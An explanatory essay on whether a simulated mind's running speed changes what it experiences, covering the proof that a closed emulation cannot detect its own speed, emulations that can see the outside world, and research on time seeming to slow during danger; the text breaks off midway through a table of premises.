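# Whether a digital mind's running speed can change what it experiences

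## What is a digital mind, and what does changing its speed change?

A digital mind is a mind produced by a running computer program. Philosophers disagree about whether any program could have experiences, but the literature on speed assumes, for the sake of argument, that some could. The speed of such a mind would be adjustable. A human brain runs at roughly one speed, while a program's speed depends on the computer running it. Ten minutes in which a simulated woman drinks her coffee might take less than a second on one computer and most of a morning on another, even though the program goes through the same steps in the same order.

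Many writers on the subject think she could not notice the difference. Some also think her experience would be the same at any speed, and just as good or bad for her.

### Emulations, states and steps

The usual example of a digital mind is the emulation, or upload, a program that copies the detailed workings of a particular brain. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe how engineers would scan the brain's structure in detail, build a software model from the scan and run the model on suitable hardware. In their usage, a mere simulation reproduces a system's outward behavior, while an emulation also reproduces the chain of causes inside the system, at some chosen level of detail.

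*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well, but if a friend asks about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent something. An emulation would either retrieve the stored trace of the memory or report that there was none.

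Nobody has emulated a human brain. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses (the contacts between nerve cells) is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate. Mapping of the fruit fly is much further along. After a wiring map of the male fly's central nervous system was released in 2026, hobbyists connected virtual fly brains to video games, and some onlookers worried that the flies were suffering. Mineault (2026) replied in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains were not conscious. The arguments about speed therefore concern an imagined machine, although existing brain models show how such a machine would work.

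Those models advance in steps. At each step the program has a state: everything it has stored, from which it computes the next step. For a model brain this includes the condition of every neuron, the strength of every synapse and the signals still on their way from one cell to another. Sandberg and Bostrom write the process as

x(t + 1) = f(I, x(t))

where x(t) is the state at step t, I is whatever input arrives from outside, and f is a fixed rule. The letter t counts steps. It does not count seconds on anybody's clock, and the rule gives the same next state whether the computer takes a microsecond or a week to apply it. By their strict definition, one system emulates another if it follows the same rule, allowing for a one-to-one translation between the two sets of states. A voltage across a cell membrane may thus become a number in a memory chip.

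*Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes one such cycle in a model of a small patch of cortex, with about 77,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Each processor core moves its own neurons forward by one time step and records which of them fired. The machine gathers these firings into lists and sends the lists to the cores that hold the relevant synapses. Before the next step begins, those cores add each signal to the receiving neuron's pending input, at the simulated time set by the transmission delay.

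A run is one physical execution of a program from a given starting state. Its speed factor is the number of seconds of brain activity the computer simulates in one second of clock time. Neuroscientists more often quote the reciprocal, clock time divided by model time, which *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) calls the real-time factor. The paper's history of the same cortical model shows how widely speed can vary. In 2014 a computer needed several minutes to simulate one second of activity, a speed factor below 1/100. By 2023 a purpose-built system had reached a speed factor of 20, and Schöfmann and colleagues have since reached 22.7.

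### Ten minutes at three speeds

Suppose a whole-brain emulation advances in steps of one millisecond and runs through ten minutes of simulated activity. Ten minutes is 600 seconds, and each second contains 1,000 steps, so the run has 600,000 steps. The speed factor determines how long the computer takes to compute them.

| Speed factor | Steps | Clock time per step | Clock time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|
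| 1,000 | 600,000 | 1 microsecond | 0.6 seconds |
| 1 | 600,000 | 1 millisecond | 10 minutes |
| 1/17 | 600,000 | 17 milliseconds | 2 hours 50 minutes |

The slow speed comes from Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), in which a man wakes as a software copy of himself, in a model of his brain that runs seventeen times slower than the original.

The runs differ in clock time and in every physical rate that goes with it. The fast computer performs more operations per second than the slow one and holds each state for a much shorter time. More happens in the outside world between steps of the slow run than between steps of the fast one. A technician's heart beats perhaps once during the whole fast run and some 12,000 times during the slow one. All the runs have the same states, in the same number and order, and the same rule leads from each state to the next. If the simulated kitchen has a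 wall clock, its hands are part of the state, and they advance by ten minutes in all three runs.

Changing the speed of a run, in the sense that matters here, leaves its list of states unchanged. It is easy to confuse this with changing the length of the steps, which produces a different list and so a different computation. Senk and colleagues note that models of this kind usually update at least every 0.1 milliseconds of model time. At that step length, the same ten minutes would take six million steps.

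Sandberg and Bostrom point out that two emulations of one brain can diverge because of noise, or because chaotic dynamics magnify tiny differences. To keep the list fixed, the comparison therefore assumes that every run starts from exactly the same state and takes any "random" numbers from the same stored sequence. It also assumes, at first, a closed run, which receives nothing from outside, not even the reading of a real clock. A camera pointed at the street would feed different pictures into the fast and slow runs, and their states would soon diverge.

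The change of speed must also be uniform, multiplying the rate of every part of the system by the same number. Real hardware doesn't always behave this way. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), a fruit fly brain model ran faster than real time on a brain-inspired chip when few of its neurons were firing, but lost that advantage as activity rose. An emulation on such a chip would slow down whenever more of its neurons fired. Philosophers use the uniform case as an idealisation because it isolates speed from everything else.

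To cover experience, Sandberg and Bostrom define a "mind emulation" as one that produces mental states of the same kind as the original brain would have produced. They note that this definition presupposes multiple realizability, the view that different physical materials can give rise to the same mental state. Anyone who believes that only living tissue can be conscious will say that none of the three runs contains experience, so for them the question of speed does not arise. Accepting multiple realizability does not settle the question, because someone could still suspect that silicon must run at roughly the speed of neurons to produce the same mental states.

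### Objective, judged and felt duration

The word "duration" has several distinct meanings in this debate. Objective duration is how long something lasts by a clock that travels with the subject. A dental filling, for example, might take six minutes by the patient's watch. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) specifies a travelling clock because, under special relativity, observers in relative motion can disagree about the time between two events but will agree on what the subject's own clock shows. For a digital mind, the clock sits beside the computer.

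Judged duration is how long the subject believes something lasted. The dental patient, for example, may be convinced that the drilling took five minutes. Mogensen observes that a person who is in pain for six minutes but believes throughout that it was five is no better off for the mistake, because such beliefs do not change the pain.

Felt duration is how long an experience feels while the subject is having it, and it is supposed to be different again. A minute of pain feels longer than a minute of good conversation, even to someone who is watching the clock and knows that each lasted a minute. Some experimental evidence supports separating felt duration from judged duration. Mogensen cites studies using sounds of up to half a minute, in which people's reports that time was passing quickly or slowly were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound lasted.

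Felt duration is still hard to pin down. Mogensen cites a case from the psychological literature in which a student's steering failed at 60 miles per hour. The student said the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. The student may have felt the time pass that slowly, or may only have formed that belief afterwards. Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, discusses an experiment in which volunteers dropped from a platform while watching a display that alternated slightly too fast for the eye to follow. The experimenters reasoned that the volunteers should be able to follow the display if their experience had really slowed down. They could not, although they later judged their own falls to have lasted much longer than other people's. The experimenters concluded that the falls seemed longer only in retrospect. That inference is open to challenge because, as Lee points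 out, time might feel slower without vision becoming any sharper.

In the 600,000-step example, the objective duration of the slowest run is 17,000 times that of the fastest. Judged duration is presumably the same in both, if the program's beliefs are part of its states. Whether felt duration is also the same is disputed.

### Three claims about speed

Mogensen opposes a line of thought that many people find natural. In his example, tiny probes record every detail of a woman's neural activity from birth to death. Engineers then use the recordings to simulate her whole life several times, with some runs finishing within an hour and others taking decades. People reason that the simulated woman cannot tell which run she is in, so her experiences feel exactly the same in each, and so each life must go equally well for her. These are three separate claims, and some could be true while others are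 false.

One claim is that a mind in a closed run cannot notice its own speed. This concerns what the mind can know, remember or report. It rests on the premise that noticing something must change the program's states, for example by adding a new belief, and the proof consists mostly of working out what that premise implies.

Speed invariance is the further claim that a uniform change in speed leaves experience the same. Failing to notice a difference does not show that there is none. For example, a person reading at dusk may not notice the page growing dimmer, even though her experience of it at eight o'clock differs from her experience at seven.

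To draw a conclusion about experience from the mind's states, the argument needs a premise about what experience depends on. Philosophers usually express such premises in terms of supervenience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the slogan that A supervenes on B when "there cannot be an A-difference without a B-difference." For example, if a forger copies a painting molecule for molecule, the copy must have the same arrangement of colours, so the arrangement of colours supervenes on the molecules. The painting's price doesn't supervene on them, because the original will still sell for more than the copy.

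Almost everyone, including many who think that mind and body are distinct, accepts that the mental supervenes on the physical in some sense, so that there can be no mental difference without a physical one. This principle does not imply speed invariance. The three runs differ physically because their parts change at different rates, so their experiences could also differ without violating the principle. Speed invariance follows only from the much stronger premise that experience supervenes on the states and their order alone.

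The last claim is that the mind's life goes equally well at every speed. Even if the runs feel alike at each corresponding step, someone might hold that a pain lasting nearly three hours is worse than one lasting 0.6 seconds. To rule this out, the argument needs the premise that the duration that matters is how long a pain or pleasure feels, not how long it lasts by the clock. Mogensen disagrees with the natural line of thought over this claim about welfare, and only for the part of welfare that depends on how a life feels. Welfare may also include other goods, such as the fulfilment of desires. On some theories, a desire counts for more the longer the person has held it, so the question of whether clock time matters also arises for goods that are not feelings.

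## Why can a closed simulated mind not notice its own speed?

The easiest of the three claims about speed to defend is that a mind in a closed run cannot notice how fast it is running. The rule that leads from one state to the next does not depend on clock time, so a fast run and a slow run that start in the same state will match at every step. The mind therefore has the same thoughts about its speed in both runs.

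### The proof

Let s(n) be the program's state after n steps. In a closed run, the rule F needs only the current state to give the next one:

s(n + 1) = F(s(n))

Suppose engineers run the program twice from the same starting state, once fast and once slowly. Call the states of the fast run a(n) and those of the slow run b(n), so that a(0) = b(0). If the runs agree at some step n, they must also agree at the next, because

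a(n + 1) = F(a(n)) = F(b(n)) = b(n + 1)

The runs match at step 0, so they match at step 1 and, by induction, at every later step. In the example of ten simulated minutes, state number 600,000 is the same whether the computer reaches it after 0.6 seconds or after nearly three hours.

Suppose that at step 400,000 of the slow run, the woman drinking her coffee notices that everything is dragging. She must then have a belief or memory that she lacks in the fast run, make a remark, or show surprise, meaning whatever makes her stop and pay attention. The argument assumes that the program's states determine all of these. The fast run has exactly the same states, so she also believes that everything is dragging in the fast run, where everything is racing. This holds even if a thought takes several hundred steps to form, because both runs go through the same states in the same order.

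She can still have opinions about her speed. For example, she may suspect that her computer is slow because she has read about emulations. She will suspect this at the same step of every run, so she will be wrong in the fast run and right only by luck in the slow one.

The proof also works for a mind that changes continuously. Suppose a system obeys the equation dx/dt = f(x), which has only one solution from each starting state. Multiplying every rate by k produces a system that, at time t, is in the state the original reaches at time kt, so it follows the same path k times as fast.

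Computer engineers use similar reasoning to keep services running when machines fail. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, describes running copies of one program on several computers. The copies start in the same state and process the same requests in the same order, so they produce the same output. If up to t computers may fail in arbitrary ways, 2t + 1 copies are enough, because the working computers can outvote the faulty ones. The vote would be unreliable if a working computer gave different answers merely because it was slower. Schneider therefore requires that the program's outputs be "completely determined by the sequence of requests it processes, independent of time".

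*Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (Moravec, 1998) applies the idea to people by describing a simulated person in a simulated world, on a computer with no connection to anything outside. The person might work out the laws of that world by experiment, but could not discover what sort of computer was running it, or even that there was one. If engineers moved the program to a computer of a different speed, only people outside would notice.

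### Timing a pendulum

Suppose the woman tests her suspicion by hanging a weight on a string about a metre long and timing its swing with a stopwatch. A real pendulum of that length takes two seconds to swing out and back, so in a faithful simulation with one-millisecond steps it takes 2,000 steps. But the stopwatch is simulated too, and its hand advances one second every 1,000 steps.

| Speed factor | Clock time for one swing | Clock time for one stopwatch second | Her reading |
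|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 milliseconds | 1 millisecond | 2 seconds |
| 1 | 2 seconds | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| 1/17 | 34 seconds | 17 seconds | 2 seconds |

If each step takes τ seconds of clock time, the swing lasts 2,000τ seconds and each stopwatch second lasts 1,000τ. Her reading is the ratio of the two, which is 2 for any τ. Counting her pulse or humming a familiar tune wouldn't reveal a change in speed either, because her heart and her sense of rhythm run on the same computer and slow down with the pendulum.

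A technician watching the slow run on a screen can immediately tell that it is slow. The pendulum takes 34 seconds to swing by the technician's watch, as if gravity were 289 (17 × 17) times weaker than on Earth. The simulated woman would still calculate the ordinary strength of gravity from her own measurements.

### Outside input and real clocks

Her test would work if she could borrow the technician's watch. It would show 0.002 seconds for each swing in the fast run and 34 seconds in the slow one. The reading would be an input, and the rule would become

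s(n + 1) = F(s(n), I(n))

Since the input I(n) differs between the runs, their states can differ too.

Schneider gives an example of how outside input makes speed matter. A program repeatedly reads a sensor, calculates an adjustment and sends it to a control device. If the sensor's value changes over time, the adjustments depend on how fast the program repeats the cycle. Suppose the sensor is in a tank that cools by one degree a minute. A computer gets sixty readings per degree of cooling if it reads the sensor every second, but only one if it reads the sensor once a minute.

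Schneider solves this by having a separate process read the sensor and pass each value to the program as a request, so that the program's responses depend only on the values it receives. Similarly, if engineers filmed a street and gave an emulation the same frame at the same step of both runs, the induction would still hold, because the proof requires only that the inputs match step by step. A closed run trivially meets this requirement, but a run with a live camera would not, and a mind in that run might well notice its speed.

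A real clock can affect a program even when no clock is visible in the simulated world. *Execution replay* repeats a program's run exactly to find its faults. According to the survey *Execution replay and debugging* (2000), it works only if requests for the time of day return the same answers as before. Even if an emulation used the time of day just once, to choose its first random number, the states of two otherwise identical runs could diverge from then on.

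Keeping real time out of a program can take some effort. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Gupta, Yocum and colleagues (2006) wanted to test software on networks faster than any they had, so they slowed the operating system's clock. When the clock counted one second for every ten that passed, data arriving at one gigabit per second seemed to arrive at ten gigabits per second. Their operating system, Linux, could draw on up to five sources of time. The researchers rescaled the time readings, the regular timer signals, the alarms and the operating system's readings of a counter in the processor. An application could still read that counter directly and get the true value.

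### Chance, lost signals and coarser steps

Brain models often include randomness. In the cortical model that researchers use to compare computers, for example, the input from the rest of the brain can be signals that arrive at random moments. If the fast and slow runs used different random numbers, the woman might spill her coffee in one and not in the other. The proof still holds for the random numbers that programs normally use, because the computer calculates them from a stored starting number that is part of the state, but it would fail for numbers taken from physical noise.

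Random noise in the computer would not help a simulated mind notice its speed. Noise would make two runs diverge even at the same speed, and as long as the noise does not depend on speed, every possible history is as probable in a fast run as in a slow one. If one run in a thousand leads the mind to believe that its computer is slow, that proportion will be the same at every speed.

Researchers who run the cortical model on a new machine usually check for this weaker, statistical agreement by comparing measures such as average firing rates with those of a reference simulation. Senk and colleagues mention a finding that the measured correlations stay the same even if every synapse of a given type has the average strength for that type. An emulation simplified in this way might pass these checks despite having lost any memories stored in the individual strengths.

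Timing errors are a more serious problem than chance, because they can depend on the speed. A large emulation would run on many processors that need signals from one another. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Rhodes, Peres and colleagues, 2019) describes a machine on which a timer triggers each update. An earlier team had run the paper's cortical model on this machine twenty times slower than real time, so that every processor could finish its work before the next update. The results agreed closely with a reference simulation, even for single neurons.

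The faster an emulation runs, the less time its hardware has for each step. In the stretch of activity that Rhodes and colleagues analysed, the model produced about 25 signals per step on average, but at the peaks there were 55 from excitatory neurons and 38 from inhibitory ones. A machine designed for the average would fall behind at these peaks or lose information. Rhodes and colleagues got the model to run in real time by dividing the work differently among the processors. If an emulation lost signals only at high speed, the woman might become muddled in the fast run and stay clear-headed in the slow one, and her confusion would then be a clue to her speed.

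Even when no signals go missing, the order in which processors finish can change the result, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds the small numbers to 100 one at a time, it rounds the total back down to 100 each time. If it adds the small numbers together first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. *Distributed Order Recording Techniques for Efficient Record-and-Replay of Multi-threaded Programs* (2026) describes scientists whose results varied from run to run after they split a program's work among threads, which are sequences of instructions that can run at the same time.

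Engineers can eliminate such differences. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes a tool that records everything entering a program from outside, along with the timing of any interruptions. It runs only one thread at a time, so threads cannot race to change the same memory. When the tool replays the run, the program's memory matches the original with few exceptions, even though recording and replaying affect how long the program takes.

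The last condition is that a faster run must compute the same steps sooner. Coarser steps often take less computation, but Senk and colleagues stress that speeds are worth comparing only between simulations of equal accuracy. Suppose a neuron's voltage leaks away with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, and the program uses the simplest update method, which removes a fraction h/10 of the voltage at each step of h milliseconds. With one-millisecond steps, the neuron keeps 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its voltage after 10 milliseconds. With five-millisecond steps, it keeps 0.5², or 25%. The next signal might then make the neuron fire in one simulation but not in the other.

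A mind made of such neurons might think differently when its steps were coarser, and its makers might mistakenly blame the speed. They could check by slowing the coarse program until it took as long as the fine one, and they would find that the two still differed.

### Egan's foregone conclusion

In *Permutation City*, Paul Durham experiments on a software copy of himself to test whether changing how the computer runs the copy affects what the copy experiences. Readers have objected that the copy's starting state determines his state of mind at the end, so the result is fixed in advance. In *The Dust Theory*, his FAQ about the novel, Egan (2007) agrees that "the experiments prove nothing".

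Suppose the copy says after a slow run that it felt normal. By the induction, he would have said the same after a run at any speed. As long as his states were the same, he would also have said it if the slow run had felt sluggish, or like nothing at all.

The point can be put in terms of probability. Let R be the copy's report and D the hypothesis that slowing a run changes the experience. Given the starting state and the rule, the copy is certain to make the report whether or not D is true:

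P(R | D) = P(R | not D) = 1

A piece of evidence should change our confidence in a hypothesis only if its probability depends on whether the hypothesis is true. This report is equally likely either way. A complaint that the run felt slow would be just as uninformative, because the copy would have made the same complaint at normal speed. We cannot use his words to detect a difference in experience between the runs, though they might still be evidence about other matters. If he complains of toothache in both runs, for example, perhaps he has toothache in both.

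Emulations would report no change when run at a different speed, but their reports are not evidence for speed invariance. An emulation goes through the same states at any speed, and those states would produce the same reports even if the experiences were different.

Egan adds that Durham and his copies still want to run the experiments in case something surprises them, a wish Egan calls arguably irrational but not absurd. If a copy showed surprise only in the slow run, it would mean one of the conditions had failed. Perhaps a processor had dropped a signal, or the program had read a real clock. Comparing the copies' reports from different runs would therefore be a good way to test the computer.

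### From states to experience

If the conditions hold, the proof shows that the runs have the same state at every step, so everything the state determines is also the same. If the state determines the mind's beliefs, this includes its beliefs about how much time has passed.

It is less certain that the proof covers felt duration. Lee argues that a stretch of experience has no felt length of its own, and that the closest thing to one is how long it seems when the subject looks back on it. If so, the proof nearly covers felt duration, because the woman looks back with the same memories in both runs. But her impression of how long it lasted is also an experience, so the proof covers it only if the states determine experiences as well. Lee rejects the view that felt length is part of what an experience is like while it lasts. If that view is right, the induction does not rule out that felt length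 varies with speed while every memory and remark stays the same.

The proof compares moments in the two runs that have the same step number. Matching them by clock time would pair different moments. Half a second after the start, the woman in the fast run has lived through more than eight simulated minutes, and the woman in the slow run through about 29 milliseconds. Mogensen argues that matching by clock time seems to assume that objective duration matters, while matching by experienced time seems to assume the opposite. Matching by step is clearly right for a claim about states, because the rule works in steps, but it may not be the right way to compare experiences.

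The rule specifies only which state follows which. It leaves out how much clock time each step takes, just as it leaves out the heat of the processors and the weight of the computer, so the proof alone does not show that any of these is irrelevant to experience.

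## What does a sped-up mind notice when it can see the outside world?

A mind in a closed run cannot notice its speed, because every clock it can consult speeds up or slows down with it. Writers on uploading usually imagine emulations that can see the outside world. They expect a fast emulation to find people absurdly slow, and a slow one to find them too quick to follow. Both expectations are reasonable and consistent with the proof.

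### Fast and slow emulations

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects a typical emulation, or "em", to run 1,000 times faster than a human brain. In the chapter *Scales*, he estimates how much faster ems could go. Signals travel at 0.5 to 120 metres per second in nerve fibres and at about half the speed of light on a circuit board, which is between one million and 300 million times faster. The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. A real neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If computing one firing took 10,000 of these switching times, the em could run about a million times faster than a brain. Hanson adds that energy and cooling costs might keep ems slower than that.

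Ems could also run very slowly to save money. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that halving an em's speed roughly halves the cost of computing it, but the em still needs the same amount of memory, so below a certain speed, memory is the main cost and slowing the em further saves little. Even so, speeds might differ so much that some ems live whole lives in the time others take to start a single thought.

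*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes what a mind running 10,000 times faster than a brain would see if a friend dropped a teacup. The cup would drift towards the carpet for several hours, leaving the mind time to read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. This somewhat overstates the time available. A fall of one metre takes 0.45 seconds, which the mind would experience as about 75 minutes. For the fall to last three hours, the cup would have to drop from nearly six metres.

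The Copy in Egan's *Permutation City* has the opposite problem. He is slowed by a factor of seventeen, so the outside world seems too fast to him. He imagines using a robot body in the real world, where he would blunder about in a "lightning-fast blur of human activity". When the man he was copied from speaks to him over a video link, the Copy hears a brief squeak.

### Why these cases are not counterexamples

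Suppose the simulated woman can see a real kitchen through a live camera. Let w(t) be the picture the camera takes at clock time t, h the simulated time per step, and k the speed factor. Each step takes h/k seconds of clock time, so at step n she receives the picture

I(n) = w(nh/k)

Changing k changes which picture she receives at a given step. If a step takes one millisecond at normal speed, a falling cup is in view for 450 steps at that speed, 4.5 million at Bostrom's speed and about 26 at the Copy's. The proof does not cover runs whose inputs differ at the same step, so it does not rule out her coming to believe that she is running fast or slow. Such runs do not refute speed invariance either, because the difference in what she sees is enough to explain any difference in her experience.

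Engineers could make the inputs match again by changing the speed of the pictures as well. If they play the camera's footage at r times its normal speed, she receives

I(n) = w(rnh/k)

The speeds now matter only through their ratio, r/k. When r equals k, the picture at step n is w(nh) at every speed, so the induction works as it does for a closed run.

| Speed factor, k | Playback speed, r | Outside seconds shown per simulated second, r/k | How the kitchen looks |
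|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Normal |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1/1,000 | Almost frozen |
| 1 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 | Almost frozen |
| 1/17 | 1 | 17 | A blur |
| 1/17 | 1/17 | 1 | Normal |

In both runs where the kitchen looks almost frozen, she sees the same pictures at the same steps, so she could not tell from the pictures whether the engineers had sped her up or were showing her a film in slow motion.

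For a slow mind, engineers can record an event and replay it slowly. In Egan's novel, a second window replays the squeak "four octaves lower", and the Copy hears ordinary speech. Each octave down halves the frequency, so the replay is 16 times slower, close to the factor of 17 that the Copy needs. To see events at normal speed, a fast mind would need a recording made in advance, because a live broadcast cannot run ahead of the events it shows.

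A recording cannot replace a conversation, however, because the other speaker has to respond to what the emulation says and so must run at the same speed. Visitors to Egan's Copies have to slow their own minds by a factor of seventeen. A five-hour visit with a great-grandfather therefore takes 85 hours of outside time, or about three and a half days, so most relatives prefer to exchange videos.

Ems of equal speed could meet in virtual reality without this trouble if they were close together. Hanson calculates that ems running at 1,000 times human speed need to be within 15 kilometres of each other. Light takes about 100 microseconds to travel that far and back, which is a tenth of a second of simulated time. If one were on the far side of the Earth, the other would wait more than two simulated minutes for each reply.

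Hanson also suggests that faster ems would suit proportionally smaller bodies. At 1,000 times human speed, the body would be about a millimetre tall. A leg a thousandth as long can take a step in a thousandth of the time without its foot moving any faster, so the em's movements would keep up with its thoughts. The em could still tell that it was sped up by how slowly things fell. A crumb takes 14 milliseconds to fall one millimetre, about the em's height, which would seem like 14 seconds to the em.

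### Thought as a measure of time

The equations show when an emulation could notice its speed, but not how the mismatch would feel. Accidents offer some evidence, because survivors often report that their thoughts raced while everything around them slowed down. *Time slows down during accidents* (Arstila, 2012) cites a 1976 survey of 85 people who had faced life-threatening danger. Time had seemed to slow down for 75% of them, and 68% said their thoughts had sped up.

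Phillips (2013), in *Perceiving the Passing of Time*, explains both reports by arguing that we perceive how long an event lasts partly by comparing it with our own thinking, imagining and remembering. Suppose a climber usually has two thoughts in a second but has ten during a one-second fall. She experiences the fall as lasting for ten thoughts, but her experience doesn't include a length in seconds, so she has to draw on memory to judge it. She will conclude that the fall was slow if she relies on how much she usually thinks in a second, or that her mind was fast if she relies on how far things usually fall in a second.

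Phillips thinks the double report is hard to explain if we perceive duration absolutely. People who only saw the world slow down should report thinking at their usual rate, and people who only noticed faster thoughts should report that the world was moving normally. His theory also avoids a puzzle about how long the experience lasts. If the climber experienced her one-second fall as lasting ten seconds, and an experience must last as long as the event it presents, she would still be experiencing the fall nine seconds after hitting the ground. On Phillips's account, the experience can end when the fall does, because ten thoughts can fit into one second.

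He applies the theory to Speeded-Up Earth, a planet the philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined, where everything happens twice as fast as it does here. Phillips concludes that a man on Earth and his counterpart there would have identical experiences of duration. In terms of the kitchen camera, k and r have both doubled. This conclusion goes beyond the closed-run proof because it depends on Phillips's view that experience presents only relative durations. Peacocke used the same planet to argue for the opposite view.

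Arstila similarly proposes that "when we become faster, the world appears slower to us". He suggests that danger triggers the release of norepinephrine, a chemical that speeds up attention and decision-making. The brain area that supplies it can respond within 100 to 150 milliseconds, which is fast enough to matter in a car crash.

Arstila argues that faster thought does not feel fast by itself, because we also need a sense of what is normal. We notice the change when we interact with the world and find, for example, that a car has moved less than usual while our attention shifted from one thing to another. He cites a patient with Parkinson's disease whose movements had become very slow. They seemed normal to him except when he looked at the clock on the ward wall, which seemed to be going exceptionally fast. Like Egan's Copy, he needed something outside himself to reveal his speed.

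### The free-fall experiment

All this assumes that people in danger experience the world as slow at the time. *Does Time Really Slow Down during a Frightening Event?* (Stetson, Fiesta and Eagleman, 2007) reports the free-fall experiment that Lee discusses. The experiment tested one version of this assumption, that fear lets people see faster changes, much as a slow-motion camera records them.

The experimenters built a wrist-worn display that alternated between a digit and the same digit with its lit and unlit parts reversed. When the images alternate slowly, the digit is easy to read. Above a certain rate, they blend into a uniform patch because the brain combines whatever it sees within a short interval. On the ground, the experimenters shortened the cycle by 6 milliseconds after each correct answer until the volunteer failed three times in a row. The average threshold was 47.4 milliseconds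 for the 13 people tested by day and 33.4 milliseconds for the seven tested at night.

The experimenters then set each display to a cycle 6 milliseconds shorter than its wearer's threshold. The volunteers tried to read the numbers while falling backwards for 31 metres into a net, which took 2.49 seconds. They did no better than people who took the same test on the ground.

Seven volunteers also estimated how long the fall lasted. After watching someone else fall, they imagined their own fall and timed it with a stopwatch, averaging 2.17 seconds. After falling, they timed it again from memory, and the average rose by 36% to 2.96 seconds. The experimenters calculated that the volunteers should have scored 79% on the display if their vision had sped up by the same 36%, but they scored far less. The experimenters attribute the longer estimates to the richer memories that fear creates.

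Much of the 36% rise came from an initial underestimate, since the first estimate was 13% too short and the second 19% too long. Arstila points out that people often underestimate how long a task will take before they have done it. He also doubts that the fall was like an accident, because the volunteers had watched someone else do it and had waited in a harness while a winch lifted them. He objects that the paper does not report anyone asking the volunteers whether time had slowed down. It does report that they described the fall as having "seemed to take a very long time", but this could describe either the experience or the memory of it.

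Lee's objection, that time might feel slower without sharper vision, fits the theory of Arstila and Phillips. Their theory requires only that people think more during the fall, and nobody measured that. Stetson and colleagues therefore have good evidence against a general slow-motion effect, at least in a planned fall, but much weaker evidence that the slowness exists only in memory.

Arstila argues that memory alone cannot explain why survivors report faster thoughts. If they had the usual number of thoughts and later overestimated how long the danger lasted, they should remember thinking slowly. Some also seem to have acted on the extra thoughts, which suggests they did not invent them afterwards. One jet pilot reported taking about three seconds to recall more than a dozen actions needed to save the aircraft. This is a serious difficulty for the memory explanation, although the pilot's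 account also comes from memory.

The same problem limits what we can learn from asking survivors. In a poll described in Scientific American's *Why Time ‘Slows’ When You’re in Danger*, 87% of 280 people believed their experience of slowed time was real and had happened in the moment, but a vivid, mistaken memory could produce the same belief.

There is some evidence that vision itself can speed up in other circumstances. Yong (2012), in *Ready steady slow*, reports five experiments in which Nobuhiro Hagura found that people process visual information faster when preparing to move, and that the world seems slower to them as a result. If so, the sense of slowness may have more than one cause.

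A sped-up emulation with a live camera would easily pass the test that the falling volunteers failed. For an emulation of one of the daytime volunteers, a typical display would have a cycle of 41.4 milliseconds, just too short to read at normal speed. If the emulation ran twice as fast, each cycle would last 82.8 milliseconds of simulated time, well above the threshold of 47.4. Even a speed-up of about 15% would be enough to reach the threshold. Speeding up an emulation speeds up its vision along with its thoughts, whereas fear may speed up only some parts of the brain. The volunteers' failure is therefore no reason to doubt Bostrom's floating teacup.

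### Getting used to a new speed

An emulation of a human brain would wake up with human expectations, so a teacup that took over an hour to fall would astonish it, though the surprise might not last. Arstila describes an experiment in which volunteers pressed a key and saw a flash after a short delay. They got used to the delay, and when the experimenters removed it, the flash seemed to come before the key press. Arstila concludes that our sense of normal timing adjusts to circumstances, and that we notice only changes that happen faster than it can adjust. This may be why coffee does not make the world seem slow, even if it speeds up our thinking.

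Nobody knows whether a mind could adapt to a world 1,000 times slower than the one it remembered. But people live among trees that grow too slowly to see, and looking at a tree does not make them feel that time is dragging. An em that had always seen humans move about that slowly might not feel it either.

Mogensen concludes that time should seem neither fast nor slow to any mind that perceives the world in its usual way. He applies this to animals as well as emulations. A person sees a flickering light as steady once it flashes about 60 times a second, while the pied flycatcher, a small songbird, can still see the flicker at up to 146 flashes a second. The bird may see details of a fly's movements that we miss, but the world should not seem slow to it, because it has no memory of a faster one.

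The em can notice only the ratio between its own speed and the world's, and that ratio feels strange only if the em is used to a different one. Even if the ratio felt normal, the em could tell that it was fast by looking at the technician's watch, just as an astronomer knows that the Earth is moving without feeling it.

The feeling that time has slowed is therefore a poor guide to whether two minds differ in felt duration. A human and an em long used to its speed might both say that time was passing normally, even if a minute of clock time felt longer to one than to the other. To compare them, Mogensen proposes finding out what changes within one mind when time seems to slow down, then asking whether the normal level of that factor differs between minds. If the factor is the amount of thought per second of outside events, the em's normal level could be 1,000 times the human one. This comparison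 needs a way to count thoughts, and Mogensen doubts that there is a natural unit, especially when the minds are very different. The problem is less severe for an em and the person it copies, since they think in much the same way.

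## What must experience depend on for the argument to work?

A closed run goes through the same states at every speed. To conclude that the experience is also the same, we need a premise that experience depends only on things that speed doesn't change. The simplest candidate is the list of states, but few philosophers think that is enough. Each thing they add ties experience more closely to the physical process, which does change with speed. The argument still works with more of these additions than one might expect.

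### Four premises

Each premise in the table is a claim about supervenience. If two runs match in the way described, their experiences must match as well.

| Premise | What has to match | Do the fast and slow runs match? | Does speed invariance follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sequence | The states and their order | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Organisation | The states, and how each part's state depends on earlier ones | Yes | Yes |
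| 3. Relative timing | Organisation, and how long each part takes compared with the others | Yes, if the change is uniform | Yes |
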